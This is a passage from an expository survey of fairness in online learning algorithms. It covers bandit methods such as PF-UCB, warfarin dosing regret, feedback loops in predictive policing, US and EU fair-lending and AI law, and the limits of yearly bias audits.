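Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, recalculates the fair shares from its current estimates. If an arriving patient's group has done less than its share of the testing, the algorithm assigns a treatment that still needs testing. Otherwise, it assigns the treatment that looks best. In a simulation of this example with 3,000 patients, total regret was 4.7% higher than under ordinary UCB.

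A weakness of the welfare measure is that it can be minus infinity even when there is no avoidable unfairness. If the new treatment were better than A's established one but worse than B's, patients from A would receive it anyway, and B would learn from them without making A worse off. B has no information that A could use, so A's gain would be zero and the measure would be minus infinity under every policy.

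The price of fairness is the share of the total gain from cooperation that the Nash solution gives up. It is 14% in the example. For G groups, Baek and Farias prove that it is at most

1 − r(2√G − 1)/G

where r is the smallest gain that any group could get at best, divided by the largest. With r = 1, the bound is 25% for four groups and 64% for 25. On random problems, the median price was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided design, it rose from 33% to 52%.

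### Warfarin doses and other evidence

Baek and Farias also apply their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fitted a linear model to records of about 5,700 patients and calculated the long-run regret of a learner that chooses between low, medium and high doses. The figures are multiples of log T, and the data label the three racial groups only as A, B and C:

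| Group | Regret alone | Lowest total regret | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C gains very little from the other groups' data. The Nash solution more than triples group C's gain and raises total regret by only 1%, but regret in group B more than quadruples. Unlike levelling down, this makes someone better off, but a doctor might still object to giving patients in B worse doses to spread the burden more evenly. The effect is smaller for age because age is one of the features the learner uses, so the two age groups share no feature combinations and data from one is less useful for the other. The paper's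 figures show that race C and the under-70s benefit most, although its discussion names race B and the over-70s as the beneficiaries.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) provides further evidence that optimizing total reward can benefit groups unequally. It trains policies on past data from random choices. On an income data set, average reward started at about 0.50 for both gender groups and rose to 0.90 for one and 0.74 for the other. The gap alone does not show that the training neglected the second group, because that group's outcomes may be harder to predict.

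Another line of work spreads the learner's losses among individuals. It scores the learner by the geometric mean of rewards, which falls sharply if some people do very badly. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) shows that a learner can achieve nearly optimal regret on this measure by trying all options equally at first and then running standard UCB.

Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that the usual measure averages over possible runs before taking the geometric mean. Suppose each patient is equally likely to get a treatment with an average reward of 0.9 or one with an average of 0.1. Every patient's expected reward is 0.5, so the usual measure is also 0.5. But in any single run, about half the patients get the worse treatment, and the geometric mean across patients is only about 0.3. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric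 mean within each run and gives an algorithm whose regret bound holds with high probability for a single run.

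## What the results ask of systems that keep learning after release

Blum and colleagues' theorem about group-unaware learners matters to a real lender only if its data resemble the slump and recovery in the proof. Suppose a lender rejects a share h of repayers during a harsh period and a smaller share l afterwards, whichever group they belong to. If a share a of group A's repayers and a share b of group B's apply during the harsh period, the groups' false negative rates differ by

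(a − b)(h − l)

The gap between the groups depends on how much the lender's rejection rate for repayers differs between the downturn and afterwards, and on how much the groups differ in the share of their repayers who apply during the downturn. The gap is the product of these two differences, so both have to be large before it becomes serious. In the proof, the two rejection rates are close to 100% and 25%, and the period with the higher rate covers half of A's repayers and none of B's, which gives a gap of about 37.5 percentage points. An ordinary downturn would be much milder. If the lender rejects 30% of repayers during the downturn and 20% afterwards, and the downturn covers half of A's repayers and 40% of B's, the gap is one point.

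### Measured gaps and worst cases

The formula assumes that each policy always treats the two groups' repayers alike. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a kind of change that preserves this. If only the groups' base rates change, while repayers and defaulters within each group keep the same features, a fixed classifier's false negative and false positive rates stay the same. Other fairness measures can still change. For example, a group's approval rate rises when more of its members are repayers. The slump in the proof changes only base rates, so the gap there comes entirely from the lender's switch between experts.

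Real populations also change in other ways. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap between racial groups ranged across test years from about 1 to 8 points in equal opportunity and from about 1 to 3 points in approval rates. The largest changes came in 2020 and 2021, but they coincided with simulated recession conditions, so they are weak evidence about real borrowers.

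Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used US Census employment records from 29 states and ten survey waves to compare models updated at fixed intervals with unchanged copies of the initial models. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When they weighted records to reflect the population, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. Black people's false positive rate was higher with updating in both cases, by 0.56 and 1.06 points, so they fared worse even in the first case, where the gap narrowed.

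These changes are far smaller than the gap in the theorem, although an average over states and waves can hide large changes in some states or waves. Figures for separate years or waves also do not show the theorem's effect, which appears only when decisions from different periods are added together.

The negative results differ in how unusual the data have to be:

| Result | What the proof requires of the data |
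|---|---|
| Group-aware learners can have unequal false negative rates | Outcomes depend on the learner's current probabilities |
| Tracking learners with one copy per group can have unequal error rates | Outcomes depend on the learner's current probabilities |
| Group-unaware learners can have unequal false negative rates | One change, halfway through |
| A single copy of multiplicative weights can have unequal error rates | The best expert changes twice, and the groups arrive in separate blocks |
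| Giving identical people identical loans at all times can cause linear regret | No change at all |
| Equal false positive rates in every round can slow learning | No change at all |

Unforeseen downturns are common, so the result for group-unaware learners rests on a more realistic scenario than the one for group-aware learners. The group-aware result requires the minority's repayers to be exactly the people the lender was almost certain to reject. But data can depend on the learner in less contrived ways, because the learner's decisions affect later data.

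### When decisions shape later data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department that sends one officer to one of two districts each day. An urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. It then adds a ball of the same colour for each incident the officer discovers.

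If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first district's long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, so no one can tell from it that the rates are equal. If the rates differ, even at 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues want to send police in proportion to crime, which here would mean 48% of visits to one district and 52% to the other.

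They also simulate the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The urn starts with 609 balls for the first district and 379 for the second. A visit uncovers 3.69 incidents on average in the first and 2.82 in the second, so the first should get 56.7% of visits. Each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, which makes old records fade. Replacing each day's random result with its average gives the following run:

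| Day | First district's share of visits | Share with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 100 | 64% | 61% |
| 500 | 81% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 57% |

On the first day, the first district gets 62% of visits but produces 68% of new records, because it has both more visits and more crime per visit. The urn counts incidents without adjusting for the number of visits, so the extra visits look like extra crime.

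The correction discards some discovered incidents, keeping each with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. If one district gets 90% of visits, the department keeps only 10% of the incidents found there and 90% of those found in the other. The lower retention rate offsets the extra visits, so new records reflect the true crime rates. Because the problem can be corrected, it is a failure of some algorithms, not an impossibility result.

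Residents' reports help too, since they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the first district's share settles at about 60%, which is close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes people report crime at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case their correction might not work.

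In the urn model, patrols change the records but not crime itself. Loans can change the borrowers as well as the records. Liu and colleagues (2018), cited by Blum and colleagues, show that common fairness constraints can harm the group they are meant to protect.

Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next one by 5 points, while a default lowers it by 10. A loan then helps a borrower, on average, only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a lender has to approve people with a 50% chance to equalize approval rates, those loans lower their average chance by 2.5 points. The group's base rate falls, and equalizing approval rates in the next round requires even riskier loans.

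A lender can satisfy a no-regret guarantee on a population that its loans have made worse off, because regret is measured only on the data that actually occurred.

### What the law allows a learner to know

Many of the positive results rely on group membership, but not all of them need it before a decision:

| Guarantee | When the learner needs a person's group |
|---|---|
| Equalized error rates, with one copy per group | Before each decision |
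| Low regret for overlapping groups, with sleeping experts | Before each decision |
| Overall calibration together with demographic parity | Only after each decision |
| Individual fairness, with an auditor who flags unfair pairs | Never |

Blum and colleagues observe that the law often prevents decision-makers from using group membership, for example in hiring, but they do not analyse the law. In US credit law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law specifically permits or requires it. A lender therefore cannot normally run separate copies of a learner for men and women. It may use otherwise restricted data to test itself, so it might be able to measure a gap that it cannot correct by treating the groups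 differently.

It is less clear whether a lender whose model ignores groups when making decisions may use group data afterward to adjust the model. The rule also forbids taking these traits into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", which a court could read as covering how the model learns.

The rule is more flexible about age. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone else, which resembles running a separate learner for each age group. But if the lender gives applicants aged 62 or older their own scorecard, it must ensure that the system does not count their age against them. A learner that updated each scorecard independently could break this condition without anyone intending it.

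The CFPB also changed what counts as discrimination when it removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The change is part of a final rule of April 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), with an effective date of July 21, 2026. The rule also stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs, which had been an exception to the ban on considering these traits.

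For race and sex, the credit rule thus pushes lenders towards group-unaware learning, where a single change in the data can produce a large gap. The CFPB no longer treats such a gap as a violation by itself, though it still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as proxies for a protected trait. Lenders still can't ignore unequal effects, because liability for them survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

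The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026, to stop the changes, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A learner that sets a separate threshold for each group could easily conflict with this rule.

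The European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems more freedom to use sensitive data, but only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective enough. This permission was part of Article 10 in the original Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved it to Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*. The EU's data protection law generally still applies alongside the Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

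These "special categories" include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Article 4a ties the permission to the Act's rules on bias in data sets, which in the original text concern training, validation and testing data. A provider could rely on the article to check and repair training data, but it probably does not allow a lender to ask each applicant's ethnic origin and choose a learner accordingly. The provider could cite Blum and colleagues' first theorem as evidence that ignoring groups is not enough. Their second theorem weakens this argument, because knowing the group does not always solve the problem either.

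Article 15 of the Act, as published in 2024, also addresses feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any remaining feedback loops. A correction like Ensign and colleagues' could help. The requirement does not limit differences in error rates, so the theorems do not show that compliance is impossible.

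According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

### What a yearly audit can show

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Such an audit can reveal that a fixed model treats groups differently, but it can miss unfairness caused by the order in which applicants arrive.

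Take the earlier example with 8,000 applicants, in which the lender rejects everyone in the first half and then follows the noisy expert. Let each half last a year, and suppose that 20 of B's applicants in the first year would have repaid, so that an auditor can calculate a false negative rate for them:

| | Group A's repayers rejected | Group B's repayers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
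| Second year | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |
| Both years | 1,250 of 2,000 (62.5%) | 520 of 2,020 (25.7%) |

Each yearly audit finds equal error rates in the two groups, but over both years the rates differ by almost 37 percentage points. Testing the lender's current model on a fixed sample would not reveal this gap either, because each expert has the same error rates in both groups.

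An audit that compares only approval rates would be even more misleading. It would find no difference in the first year, when the lender rejected everyone. In the second year, it would find that the lender approved 50% of A and 75% of B, although the lender treated the two groups' repayers equally that year.

The lender could object to the combined figures because it treated everyone who applied in the same year alike. This is a reasonable standard of fairness, and a yearly audit is suited to checking it. Blum and colleagues' standard concerns the whole period, so an auditor needs records of all decisions since the learner's release to check it. The auditor also needs to know which rejected applicants would have repaid, and the lender's records don't include this. Ceross and Zhu point out that the EU's AI Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life and monitoring after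 release. These requirements could produce the necessary records, provided those doing the monitoring combine the periods.

Even comparing an updated model with its original version is difficult. Audits usually report the size of a gap regardless of which group does worse, so chance differences do not cancel out. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance alone makes the original model appear to have a gap of about 2 points. The measured increase therefore averages only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate less variable but does not remove this bias.

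Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits to see whether an auditor could tell if updating had changed the gap in true positive rates by more than half a point. Each audit covered 12,500 people, split evenly over ten periods. With a standard method for calculating uncertainty, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 reached the right conclusion and 3 the wrong one. Another method, applied to the same data, produced 376 right conclusions and 43 wrong ones. In 13 of those 43, the auditor would have reported that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. An employer with a few hundred applicants a year could therefore learn very little from testing for such a small change.
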